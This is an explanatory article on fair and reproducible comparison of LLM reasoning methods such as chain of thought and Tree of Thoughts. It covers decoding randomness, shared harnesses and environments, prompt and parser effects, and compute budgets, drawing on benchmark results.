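# Fair and reproducible comparison of reasoning methods for large language models

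## Reasoning methods and what a comparison of them measures

A reasoning method is a procedure that determines which prompts a large language model receives and how its replies combine into an answer. The simplest method sends the question and uses the reply as the answer. Others ask the model to write out its steps, take a vote over many attempts, or search through partial solutions and discard most of them. Researchers have published many such methods since 2022. The usual evidence for a new one is a table in which it scores higher than earlier methods on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

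Such tables are hard to interpret. The new method may score higher because its procedure is better, or because its inventors wrote a better prompt, used ten times the computation, or had a lucky run. Evaluation frameworks try to rule out the last three explanations. They have to be elaborate because a single score depends so much on chance and on so many free choices.

### How a model draws its text

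A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, writes this probability as p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), where y_t is the token in position t. A decoding rule then picks one token, usually by a random draw. The software appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text.

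Two settings shape the draw. Temperature, written T, spreads or sharpens the probabilities. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, sampling at temperature T uses this instead:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent at a temperature of T = 1, lowering T to 0.7 changes them to about 57, 28 and 15 percent. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 percent. Software treats T = 0 as an instruction to always pick that token (greedy decoding).

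With the other setting, top-p, the software keeps tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.75, it drops the 20 percent token, and the other two rise from 50 and 30 percent to 62.5 and 37.5 percent. With p = 1, it keeps every token.

Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so two replies to the same prompt can diverge after a few words and reach different answers. Even at temperature zero, replies can differ for server-side reasons. Experimenters rarely try to suppress the randomness in sampling, and some methods could not work without it. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite that runs ten reasoning methods through the same code, used temperature 0.7 and top-p 1 on five of its six tasks and temperature 1 for writing sonnets.

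### The methods

Direct answering, often abbreviated IO for input-output, sends the model the problem and takes its reply as the answer. Chain of thought gets the model to write out intermediate steps first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by placing a few worked solutions in the prompt. Eight were enough for Google's PaLM 540B to reach the best accuracy then reported on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems.

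*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought for the same problem and returns the most common final answer. The temperature has to be above zero because greedy decoding would produce the same chain every time.

ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, such as looking up a document, and feeds the result of each action into the next prompt. Reflexion has the model criticise its previous attempt and try again with the criticism in the prompt. Sharon classes Reflexion as iterative repair because it revises complete solutions instead of building one up from parts. Sharon also warns that it tends to get stuck when the initial attempt is fundamentally wrong.

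*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) builds a solution from parts. The model proposes several possible next steps from a partial solution, or state, and a state evaluator scores the results. In the paper's experiments, the evaluator was the same model under a different prompt. The breadth-first version moves all surviving states forward one step at a time and keeps the best few at each level. The depth-first version follows one branch until it finishes or the evaluator rates it hopeless, then backs up and tries another.

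The remaining three methods are related to this one. Graph of Thoughts also lets the model merge and refine partial solutions. Reasoning via Planning uses the model to predict where an action would lead, and explores with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that tries many continuations and gives more tries to branches that have gone well. Fleet of Agents develops a population of partial solutions in parallel and resamples it to copy promising ones and drop weak ones.

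Most of these methods date from a time when models answered almost immediately. By 2026 many models reason at length before they answer, without an outside procedure. Potatmitis and colleagues found that, given the same direct prompts, the older GPT-4.1 Nano averaged 216 output tokens and GPT-5 Nano averaged 2,917. On the Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle that made Tree of Thoughts famous, none of the methods they compared raised GPT-4.1 Nano's score above 0.21, while the best of their models scored 0.96 with a direct prompt. For that puzzle, the choice of model now matters far more than the choice of method. Outside procedures are still used, as search, voting and the scaffolds that let agents act and observe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents Tree of Thoughts as a way to add deliberate planning to a model's reasoning, and Potatmitis and colleagues object to treating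 such procedures as a legacy concern. However, their main comparison of methods used GPT-4.1 Nano, so it gives little evidence of how much a tree search would add to a model that already reasons at length.

### One puzzle, worked through

In the Game of 24, the player combines four given numbers, using each exactly once, with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. The standard test set is puzzles 901 to 1,000 from a list of 1,362 ordered by difficulty. Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 4% of these with chain of thought and 74% with breadth-first Tree of Thoughts.

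The PyPI page for their code, *tree of thoughts llm*, gives the exact settings and a sample puzzle with the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 10. The software sends one proposal prompt per state, collects three ratings per candidate, keeps five states per round and samples at temperature 0.7.

At the start, the only state is the four numbers. The software asks the model for possible next steps, and the model replies with a list. The list might include 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 5, 6 and 6; 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves 4, 10 and 30; and 10 ÷ 5 = 2, which leaves 2, 4 and 6. Each set of remaining numbers becomes a candidate state.

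The software then scores each candidate by prompting the model three times to rate whether the leftover numbers can still make 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the software converts these ratings to numbers and adds them up. A rating could be wrong. For example, no arrangement of the leftovers 2, 4 and 6 gives 24 when all three are used, but they look promising because 4 × 6 is 24. If the model rates them "sure", a dead end may take one of the five places.

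The five highest-scoring states go through to the next round, and the procedure repeats. From 5, 6 and 6, the model might propose 5 × 6 = 30, leaving 6 and 30, and then 30 − 6 = 24 in the following round. The model then writes the steps as a single expression, (5 × (10 − 4)) − 6, which can be checked with ordinary arithmetic.

How many model calls does this take? That depends on how long the lists are. Suppose the model lists eight next steps whenever three or four numbers remain and four when only two remain, and suppose no two candidates coincide. Then, leaving out the final write-up:

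| Round | States expanded | Proposal calls | Candidates | Rating calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 68 | 204 |

That makes 215 calls for one puzzle, nearly all of them ratings, where chain of thought needs one. The count also depends on the interface, because some providers return several independent samples for a single request. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) has code for both cases. OpenAI's interface accepts the number of samples as a parameter, while Hugging Face's own requires a loop. With three ratings per request, the total falls from 215 to 79, though the model still generates the same number of ratings.

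Each of these calls gives a random result. A list of proposed steps may omit the one that leads to 24, and the ratings vary from sample to sample. Sharon points out that expanding the same state twice gives different successors, which breaks an assumption behind most proofs that a classical search will find a solution if there is one.

The cut to five states involves no random draw of its own, but it can magnify the effect of a small chance difference, because a dropped state never comes back. If "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" count 2, 1 and 0, the values Sharon uses as an illustration, three ratings can add up to only seven different totals. Forty candidates must therefore produce ties, and if a tie falls at fifth place, the arbitrary order of the list may decide which state is kept. Even after a successful search, the model can still write the final expression incorrectly.

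The record of the original experiment partly shows how much this adds up to over a hundred puzzles. When the Tree of Thoughts team reran the experiment after publication, the score was 69% instead of 74%, according to PyPI. The team attributed the difference to randomness in GPT decoding. That is plausible, but the original run took place in a notebook and the rerun used the released scripts. A small difference in the code could therefore also have contributed, and two runs are not enough to separate the two causes.

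### What a score belongs to

It is natural to say that Tree of Thoughts scores 74% on the Game of 24. Strictly, the 74% belongs to a whole configuration:

score = f(model, method, prompt, parser, environment, budget, randomness)

The parser is the code that extracts an action or a final answer from the model's text. The environment is the task code that determines which steps are legal, when an attempt ends and how to score it. The budget is the number of calls and tokens the method may use. Changing any of these may change the score even if the method stays the same.

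The result of an experiment depends on the reasoning method, the model, the prompts, the environment and randomness. To support a claim about the method, an experimenter has to hold the other factors fixed or average over them. It is natural to fix the model and the environment, and to average over randomness because a single run is a poor predictor of the next. Prompts are harder to hold fixed because methods can need different ones. For example, tree search needs a rating prompt that direct answering has no use for, so the prompts of the two methods can never match completely. A result obtained with one model also applies only to that model until someone tests another.

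A method's score can be misleading if one ignores the other factors that affect it, as depth-first Tree of Thoughts shows. Potatmitis and colleagues ran it on GPT-4.1 Nano and got an average of 0.09 over their six tasks, compared with 0.13 for direct answering and 0.41 for the breadth-first version. Its score collapsed on three of the tasks (writing code, answering questions from several documents, and college science problems) where other methods on the same model did better, and they took this as a sign of mismatched formats. If they are right, much of the 0.09 reflects how well the method's output fitted the surrounding code rather than how well the method reasons. The method itself may still be weak, since improving the prompts and parsers raised its score only from 0.13 to 0.18 and left it last of the ten methods.

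### Repeatability, replicability and fairness

People who ask for "reproducible" comparisons may want any of three things, whose names vary by field. Repeatability means getting the same outputs again. Replicability means reaching the same conclusion from new runs with new random draws. Fairness means that nothing outside the methods favours one of them.

The Tree of Thoughts rerun failed on repeatability because it scored 69% instead of the original 74%. It did well on replicability, since both scores support the same conclusion when compared with chain of thought's 4%. A result can also be repeatable without being replicable. If an experimenter stores every reply from one lucky run, replaying the files will give identical results each time, but a new run might not agree.

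Storing replies can even interfere with the method being tested. Hugging Face tells readers to turn off the cache on its service, because otherwise a repeated prompt returns the stored reply instead of the independent sample the method needs. Self-consistency would then count one reply as several votes.

A comparison of reasoning methods can be repeatable and still unfair. ReasonBENCH tested each method on GPT-4.1 Nano with its original prompts, then again with clearer prompts and better parsing. The average score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 for direct answering and from 0.28 to 0.40 for chain of thought. Suppose a paper used the improved prompts and parsing for direct answering but the original ones for chain of thought, and published all its stored replies. It would report direct answering ahead, 0.31 to 0.28, and anyone who replayed the files would get the same figures. Fresh runs might also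 put direct answering ahead, although the 95% confidence intervals of the two averages overlap slightly. Yet chain of thought scores higher when both methods use the original prompts and parsing, and also when both use the improved ones.

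## Common interfaces and shared task environments

An unfair comparison like that one can happen without bad intent. Most methods come with their own code, which carries out the method but also writes the prompts, extracts answers from replies, handles replies it cannot parse, cuts off attempts that run too long and counts the successes.

Suppose a researcher downloads one repository for Tree of Thoughts and another for Reflexion, and runs both on the Game of 24 with the same model. Both times, the model ends with the line "(5 × (10 − 4)) − 6 = 24". The Tree of Thoughts code removes "= 24" before it evaluates the expression. The Reflexion code passes the whole line to a calculator, gets an error and marks the puzzle as failed, even though the answer is correct. Someone reading the table of results couldn't tell that Reflexion had solved the puzzle.

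Ten methods and six tasks make sixty combinations, so finding such differences by hand is slow. A common interface, which is a fixed set of functions through which methods and tasks exchange information, makes this more manageable. A team can write ten method modules and six task modules instead of sixty programs. A faulty calculator would then affect Tree of Thoughts as well as Reflexion, but there would be only one calculator to fix. Until it was fixed, the fault could still distort the comparison, since a method whose prompts encourage the model to write "= 24" would lose more puzzles.

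### Search algorithm, world model and reward

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Reasoners*, presented an early library of this kind. They describe reasoning as a search for the sequence of steps with the highest total reward:

maximise Σ_t r(s_t, a_t), where s_t is drawn from P(s_t | s_(t−1), a_(t−1))

Here s_t is the state at time t, a_t is the step taken from it, and the reward r is a number for how desirable that step is. P is the world model, which gives the probability of each possible next state. The search algorithm decides which sequences to try, because there are far too many to try them all. Methods that look quite different then become different choices of the same three components:

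| Method | World model | Reward | Search algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Adds the new step to the list of earlier steps | Probability the language model gives the step | Greedy |
| Tree of Thoughts | Adds the new step to the list of earlier steps | The language model's judgement of the step | Breadth-first or depth-first |
| Reasoning via Planning | The language model predicts the resulting state | Likelihood, self-evaluation and others | Monte Carlo tree search |

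In the code, the world model is a class that creates the starting state, computes the next state and checks whether a state is final. A second class lists the possible actions and computes the reward. The search algorithm is a third class, which a user can replace without changing the other two.

A common interface lets researchers change one component at a time. Hao and colleagues ran all methods on Llama 2 70B, with worked examples from the same pool and a limit of ten on the search. Breadth-first and depth-first Tree of Thoughts used the same answer checker and differed only in the search algorithm. On GSM8K, breadth-first search got 58% of the final answers right and depth-first search got 52%. However, the limit allowed ten states per level in breadth-first search and ten finished attempts in depth-first search, so the two may have used different amounts of compute. The scores also have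 no error ranges.

Hao and colleagues' most striking result is harder to interpret. In Blocksworld, a planning task in which the model has to stack blocks in a given arrangement, Reasoning via Planning scored 0.51 and breadth-first Tree of Thoughts scored 0.09. They credit the explicit world model, which keeps track of where the blocks are. That is plausible, but Reasoning via Planning also uses a different search algorithm. Running breadth-first search with the same world model would test their explanation. The library makes this easy, but the main results table doesn't include this combination.

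Some methods fit the formula badly. It scores one sequence at a time, but self-consistency compares the final answers of many sequences. It also gives each state a single predecessor, so it can't represent how Graph of Thoughts merges two partial solutions into one.

### One step through ReasonBENCH

Potatmitis and colleagues require less of a method in the ReasonBENCH library. It only has to be able to solve a task by generating and updating states, so it need not maximise anything. They divide the software into five parts: method, environment, agent, state and model. The agent turns a state into a prompt and the model's reply into an action.

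Take the puzzle 4, 5, 6 and 10 again, with breadth-first Tree of Thoughts. One step would go like this:

1. The state contains the four numbers, with no steps taken yet.
2. The method selects this state and calls an agent that proposes next steps.
3. The agent writes the numbers into its prompt template and passes the prompt to the model object.
4. The model object sends the request to the provider, returns the text, and logs the time and tokens used.
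5. The agent finds "10 − 4 = 6" in the text and converts it into an action.
6. The environment checks that 10 and 4 are both available, computes the new state 5, 6 and 6, and reports that the attempt is not over.
7. The method calls another agent to rate the new state, then decides whether to keep it.

To test Fleet of Agents instead, the experimenter changes the method argument on the command line from `tot_bfs` to `foa`. The model object, the environment's rules and the state format stay the same. The method module changes, and so do the agents if the new method needs another kind of prompt.

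The agents are the weak point of the design because they depend on both the method and the task, so some of the sixty combinations still have to be handled separately. The package that Potatmitis and colleagues distribute keeps agents and prompts in a separate folder for each task, and a method can fail on a task simply because its agent for that task is poor.

The results suggest that this happens. With GPT-4.1 Nano, 14 of 53 combinations of method and task scored below 0.05. In every run of one experiment on sonnets, Fleet of Agents scored 1.00 and ReAct scored 0.00. The model could evidently write the sonnets, so ReAct's zero must come from the procedure, the prompts or the parsing. A common interface does not prevent such failures, but it narrows down their possible causes.

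Rewriting ten methods for one library may also leave out something that made a method work, or change its settings. The package's sample configuration keeps three states per round for Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24, whereas Yao and colleagues kept five. The sample command sets the temperature to 1.0 and allows 10,000 tokens per reply, but the experiments on this puzzle in the library's paper used a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 200 tokens, except where newer models needed more. Anyone who copies the example is therefore running a different experiment. The package's list of method arguments also omits Reflexion, one of the ten methods in the paper.

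The best way to check a rewritten method is to run the original code on the same model and see whether the scores agree over several runs, but this is not always possible. Potatmitis and colleagues excluded four published methods because the released material was incomplete or repeated runs would have cost too much. Their comparison therefore provides no evidence about methods that are hard to port.

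### What the general harnesses support

A harness is the software that runs methods on tasks, calls the model, parses the replies and computes the scores. Most large harnesses began as tools for comparing models, so they make it easy to change the model but harder to change the procedure around it.

The research group EleutherAI maintains one of the most widely used common interfaces for evaluating language models. Its documentation, *LM Evaluation Harness*, lists more than 60 benchmarks with published prompts and versioning. A preview of version 0.5, described in *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, adds named prompt formats, including one for chain of thought. Users can switch formats by adding a word to the task name. This is enough to compare direct answering with chain of thought, since each needs only one prompt.

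Tree of Thoughts cannot be implemented as a prompt format because its later prompts depend on earlier replies. One workaround is to run the search on a server that accepts the same requests as an ordinary model. The harness would then send a puzzle and receive a solution. But it would log only one exchange for a search that made two hundred calls, and its recorded costs would be wrong unless the server reported them separately.

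Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* offers standardised datasets, a common interface to models from many providers, and measures of bias, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. Readers can inspect individual prompts and replies on its web pages. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, Stanford plans no new features or new evaluations for the official leaderboards, and volunteers maintain the software. The old results remain available, but HELM would be an odd choice for a new study of reasoning methods because it is built around comparing models and is in maintenance mode.

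The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* suits the purpose best of the three. An evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver that produces an answer and a scorer that grades it. The solver can be a single model call or an agent that uses tools over many turns, so a reasoning method can be written as a solver. In one of the institute's examples, a hacking exercise, the user replaces a simple tool loop with a ReAct agent by adding `--solver=ctf_agent` to the command. The dataset, the scorer and the isolated machine on which the agent works stay the same.

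Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* recommends giving each one a default solver and scorer, and documented examples of how to override them. Inspect also has limits on messages, tokens, time and cost, which help prevent one method from using more resources than another without anyone noticing.

The solver and scorer are not always independent. Inspect's tutorial has a scorer for mathematics problems that looks for a line beginning with "ANSWER:" and marks the reply incorrect if it finds none. The accompanying solver prompts the model to write this line. If a user swaps in a tree search with prompts that don't ask for this line, the search may score zero even if it solves every problem, and the command would still run without an error.

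In some of Inspect's scorers, the model under test grades its own answers by default. Two methods that use the same model therefore have the same grader, but in a comparison of several models, each has a different grader unless the user specifies one for all of them.

### What an environment is

A dataset is a list of items, usually pairs (x, y) of a question and a correct answer. An environment is the code that turns each item into something a method can act on. It has to answer four questions about a state s:

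- legal(s): which actions may the method take?
- next(s, a): which state follows from action a?
- done(s): is the attempt over?
- score(s, y): how good is the final state, given the correct answer?

The hundred Game of 24 puzzles are a dataset. The environment includes the rule that a player may combine only numbers still available and the check that the result is 24. For direct answering, the environment has only one step, in which the model submits an answer and receives a score.

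Two experiments can share a dataset and still have different environments if they define score(s, y) differently, and this can change how methods rank. Hao and colleagues scored StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, in two ways. When they judged only the final answer, chain of thought and both versions of Tree of Thoughts scored 0.76, and Reasoning via Planning scored 0.77. When they used AutoRace, in which GPT-4 checks the written reasoning against a list of common errors, Reasoning via Planning had the lowest score of the four, 0.28, and depth-first Tree of Thoughts had the highest, 0.42. The AutoRace ranking is not necessarily the right one, because AutoRace agreed with human judgements on 79% of StrategyQA reasoning chains.

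The function next(s, a) also matters, because the benefit of a world model depends on how much the environment reports. In Blocksworld, Reasoning via Planning used the language model as the world model, having it predict where the blocks would be after each move. An environment could instead report these positions to every method. Tree of Thoughts would no longer have to work out the arrangement from a list of past moves, and the gap between 0.09 and 0.51 might shrink.

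ReasonBENCH has six environments:

| Task | Items | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 100 | The equation uses each number once and gives 24 |
| SciBench, college science and mathematics | 109 | The answer exactly matches the official solution |
| HumanEval, writing Python functions | 100 | The first submission passes a hidden set of tests |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 100 | The answer exactly matches the reference |
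| Shakespearean sonnets | 50 | The rhymes follow ABAB CDCD EFEF GG and three given words appear verbatim |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions | 50 | A language model, o3-mini, judges the answer correct |

These conditions do not fully capture whether an answer is good or correct. A dull poem counts as a perfect sonnet if it has fourteen lines and the right rhymes, and exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam also adds randomness, and Potatmitis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation they attribute to reasoning systems may come from the judge.

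Several of the tasks are samples from larger collections, so comparing scores across papers is risky. If a method can answer 40% of all HotpotQA questions, its score on 100 questions chosen at random has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. If two papers test equally good methods on separate random samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 6.9 points, so a gap of seven points could easily arise by chance. Testing both methods on the same questions removes the error caused by differences between samples, though the result may still not hold for other questions.

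### Tools, feedback and leaked answers

On HotpotQA, ReasonBENCH lets multi-step methods such as Tree of Thoughts retrieve documents and look up passages in them, while direct answering produces a single reply without retrieval or lookup. If a multi-step method scores higher, the reason may be better reasoning or just access to the right document.

One could reply that looking things up is the whole point of ReAct, so taking away the tool would mean testing something else. This is fair if the question is which system to use. It does not help with the question of whether alternating between reasoning and action is better than answering at once. For that, an experimenter needs to vary the tool and the method separately. With invented numbers, the results might be:

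| | No documents | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 20% | 38% |
| ReAct | 24% | 45% |

Direct answering without documents and ReAct with them differ by 25 points. When both methods have the same access, the gap is 4 points without documents and 7 points with them. The experimenter can give direct answering the documents by running one search on the question and pasting the results into the prompt. ReAct would still have the advantage of choosing its second search after reading the results of the first, but that advantage is part of the method.

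Tools that search the live web cause a further problem because the web changes. A method tested in June may find pages that did not exist when another method was tested in March, possibly including pages that contain the benchmark's answers. Searching a frozen copy of the documents avoids this, although the copy slowly goes out of date. If freezing is impractical, the experimenter can at least alternate between the methods over the same few days, so that changes affect them about equally.

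Environments can also leak answers through feedback. Telling a method that it has tried to use a number twice is usually harmless, since the rules are public, but feedback from the scorer can raise its score without improving its reasoning. In Inspect's hacking exercise, the ReAct agent may submit up to three answers and gets another try after a wrong one. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, a method with one attempt scores 30%, while one with three scores 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The same would happen on HumanEval if a method could run the hidden tests and revise its code until they passed.

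Potatmitis and colleagues deliberately created a leak of this kind. For three search methods on the Game of 24, they replaced the language model's ratings of partial solutions with an evaluator that knew which ones could still reach 24. Average scores rose and the spread between runs shrank for all three. The experiment is useful for diagnosis because it shows how much poor ratings harm a search, but its scores would be misleading in a table of methods, since nobody has such an evaluator for problems they have not already solved. A sensible rule is to allow a method any feedback that would be available in practice. For code, that would include example tests in the problem description but not the tests that determine the score.

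Even if an environment leaks nothing during a run, its tasks may have been in the model's training data. The Game of 24 puzzles, for example, come from a public website. Methods that use the same model all have this possible advantage, but it may help some more than others. If the model has memorized the solutions, direct answering will do well and search will have little to add.

### Environment libraries, versions and faults

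Generating new problems is one way to avoid memorised answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) provides more than 100 programs that each produce unlimited problems of one kind and check the answers automatically. Topics include algebra, logic, graphs and games. Some parameters, such as the number of nodes in a graph, set the difficulty. Others change a problem's structure or only its presentation, such as the names of variables.

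The name of a task is therefore no longer enough to identify it. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9% on code problems and 33.8% on graph problems. Readers need to know the settings to interpret a score on "graph problems".

Repeating a comparison on generated problems also requires the seed, the number that fixes the output of a pseudo-random number generator. The same seed gives the same problems as long as the parameters and the program's version are also the same. Inspect similarly lets users set a seed when it shuffles the options of multiple-choice questions, so that the order is the same each time. Two methods being compared should receive the same generated problems, since otherwise one may score higher because its problems were easier.

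Generating new problems does not fully remove the effect of training data, because Reasoning Gym is also a training library. Stojanovski and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the library's mathematics problems, and its score on MATH, a separate benchmark, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. A model trained on the same generator has learned how to solve that kind of puzzle, even though it has not memorised the answer to a new one. This training may reduce how much an outside method can improve the model's results.

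Others have since extended the approach. *TRON* (2026) contains 520 environments that generate visual problems, and it cites SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE as further text-based systems.

Reasoning Gym covers only text problems that are answered in a single reply. Methods that act over many turns need an environment that keeps running between their actions, such as a terminal or a browser. OpenEnv is an attempt to standardise such environments. Each one has three functions: `reset()` starts an attempt, `step()` carries out an action and `state()` returns information about the current state. The environment runs in a Docker container, which packages a program with the system files and libraries it needs, so two laboratories can run the same environment without first matching the software on their machines.

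Meta's PyTorch team and Hugging Face started OpenEnv. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* announced a public hub where developers could share environments and try them by hand before giving them to a model. In June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), coordination passed to a committee of nine organisations, including Nvidia and Prime Intellect. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* now also lists Microsoft. The project is still experimental, according to its own description, so results should name the exact version. The version is especially important because Hugging Face provides a command for copying an environment to one's own account, where the copy can change while keeping a similar name.

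Harbor is a framework for running agent benchmarks. *inspect-evals 0.22.0* lists Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro as examples of these benchmarks and recommends a package for running them through Inspect. Users can then run a custom agent or an existing one, such as Claude Code, on the same tasks, according to Meridian Labs' *Agents and Solvers*. A container keeps the software for these tasks fixed, but websites and commercial models that the agent calls over the network can still change.

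A shared environment can also contain errors, which then affect everyone who uses it. The release notes for version 0.4.12 of EleutherAI's harness (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*) list several repairs to well-known tasks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the software had corrupted answers that contained brackets. On the reading test RACE, it had dropped the body of the question from the prompt. Another fault made the harness return an arbitrary value in place of a median.

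The notes do not include scores from before and after the repairs, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may also differ between methods. If an environment damages the answer options, a method that copies an option word for word may lose more accuracy than one that returns a letter. At a minimum, a comparison of methods should not mix RACE scores from before and after the repair.

Meridian Labs provides an "oracle" solver for Harbor tasks that makes some faults easy to catch. It runs the reference solution instead of a model, and if that solution fails, something is wrong with the task or its configuration. This test cannot detect a scorer that accepts wrong answers, because the reference solution would still pass. A solver that does nothing would help find such scorers, since it should fail every task.

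### A task that ranks models may not rank methods

An environment without faults can still be a poor choice for a particular comparison. The Game of 24, for example, is better suited to comparing models than methods. Potatmitis and colleagues measured its signal-to-noise ratio, where the signal is how far apart the scores of different systems are and the noise is how much a score varies between runs. The ratio was 14.0 in an experiment that changed the model and 2.8 in one that changed the method.

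Nearly all of the difference in signal-to-noise ratio comes from the signal. The models' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.402, while the methods' average scores, all obtained with GPT-4.1 Nano, had a standard deviation of only 0.070. If the ratio is the standard deviation divided by the typical noise, the noise was similar, at about 0.029 for models and 0.025 for methods. Of the six tasks, the Game of 24 separated models best and methods worst.

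Yao and colleagues found a gap of 70 percentage points between Tree of Thoughts and chain of thought with GPT-4. But Hao and colleagues, using Llama 2 70B, got 0.04 for both chain of thought and breadth-first Tree of Thoughts, and 0.07 for the other two methods they tried, a difference of three puzzles in a hundred.

This is probably because search needs a model of middling ability. If the model rarely proposes or recognises a useful step, searching longer does not help much. If it solves 96% of the puzzles with a direct prompt, as the best model in ReasonBENCH did, search can add at most four percentage points. GPT-4 in 2023 fell between these extremes. How well the Game of 24 separates methods therefore depends on both the puzzle and the model, and an experimenter can check this with a small trial before running the full comparison.

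The choice of tasks also affects which method has the highest average score. Scores on HumanEval and sonnet writing had a rank correlation of 0.55 across models but −0.49 across methods, so methods that did well on code tended to do worse on sonnets. With at most ten methods, a correlation of −0.49 could easily be chance. The correlation of 0.88 between the Game of 24 and sonnet writing is less likely to be chance, and it means that a suite containing both tasks partly counts the same strength twice.

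## Prompts, answer parsers and compute budgets

A shared environment gives every method the same problems and scoring rule, but the prompts, answer parser and compute budget can still differ. Any of these three can raise a method's score without improving its procedure.

Prompts, answer parsers and compute budgets are hard to hold fixed because each can also be part of the method. Chain of thought consists largely of its prompt, so a comparison that removed the worked solutions would no longer test it. But direct answering could also use an instruction to put the answer on the last line. Tree of Thoughts needs a parser that splits a reply into possible next steps, but if its parser also removes "= 24" from a final expression, the other methods' parsers should too. A comparison should credit a method for the calls it saves by stopping early on easy questions, but not for extra calls it made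 only because its limit was ten times higher.

If a competing method could use the same prompt, answer parser or compute budget without becoming a different method, the experimenter should offer it to both.

### Better prompts and parsers for ten methods

The experiment in which Potatmitis and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Nano clearer prompts and better parsing covered all ten methods. They clarified prompts that left the answer format vague and repaired parsers that failed on harmless variations. These are the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

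| Method | Original | Improved | Gain | Interval, original | Interval, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.106 | 0.313 | 0.207 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.28–0.34 |
| Chain of thought | 0.276 | 0.398 | 0.122 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Self-consistency | 0.228 | 0.410 | 0.182 | 0.21–0.24 | 0.40–0.45 |
| ReAct | 0.295 | 0.391 | 0.096 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Reflexion | 0.282 | 0.411 | 0.129 | 0.27–0.30 | 0.39–0.42 |
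| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.050 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 0.407 | 0.506 | 0.099 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.47–0.54 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 0.336 | 0.420 | 0.084 | 0.31–0.36 | 0.39–0.46 |
| Reasoning via Planning | 0.367 | 0.403 | 0.036 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Fleet of Agents | 0.458 | 0.546 | 0.088 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.52–0.58 |

Direct answering nearly tripled its score, while Reasoning via Planning improved by only a tenth. One possible reason is that direct answering produces a single reply, so it fails the question if the parser misreads one line, whereas a search can still finish after a few replies are misread. The experiment changed prompts and parsers together, so it can't show whether this is the reason.

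Eight of the 45 pairs of methods ranked in the opposite order with the improved prompts. Chain of thought scored 0.276 and self-consistency 0.228 with the original prompts, but 0.398 and 0.410 with the improved ones. Reasoning via Planning went from 0.031 ahead of Graph of Thoughts to 0.017 behind.

None of the eight pairs shows a clear reversal, which would require the intervals to be separate both before and after the change, with the lead switching sides. Self-consistency was clearly behind chain of thought at first, but their intervals overlap after the change. This is good evidence that the improvements eliminated chain of thought's lead, but little evidence that self-consistency is now better. For Graph of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning, the intervals overlap both times.

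Fleet of Agents came first and breadth-first Tree of Thoughts second in both conditions. But six methods that had ranged from 0.228 to 0.367 ended up between 0.391 and 0.420. Much of the earlier difference between methods came from how well the prompts and parsers worked with GPT-4.1 Nano, rather than from the procedures themselves.

Eight of the ten printed intervals became wider after the improvements, and the average width rose from about 0.04 to 0.055, although Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that the improvements raised the averages and left the interval widths essentially unchanged. Rounding could explain part of the increase, and scores further from zero have more room to vary. There is no sign that better prompts made the methods steadier.

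The baseline also has an unexplained discrepancy. Direct answering scores 0.134 in the paper's main table, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.14, but only 0.106 here, with an upper bound of 0.12, although both experiments should have used the same original prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so the experiments probably differed in some other way. Comparing scores within one table is safer than comparing them across the two.

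### Replies without a usable answer

A parser can affect voting more than a single answer. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and five chains of thought end in "1/2", "0.5", ".5", "2" and "2". If the parser compares the text, 2 wins with two votes. If it compares the values, one half wins by three votes to two. A scorer that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal can't correct the first result, because the vote has already discarded the right answer.

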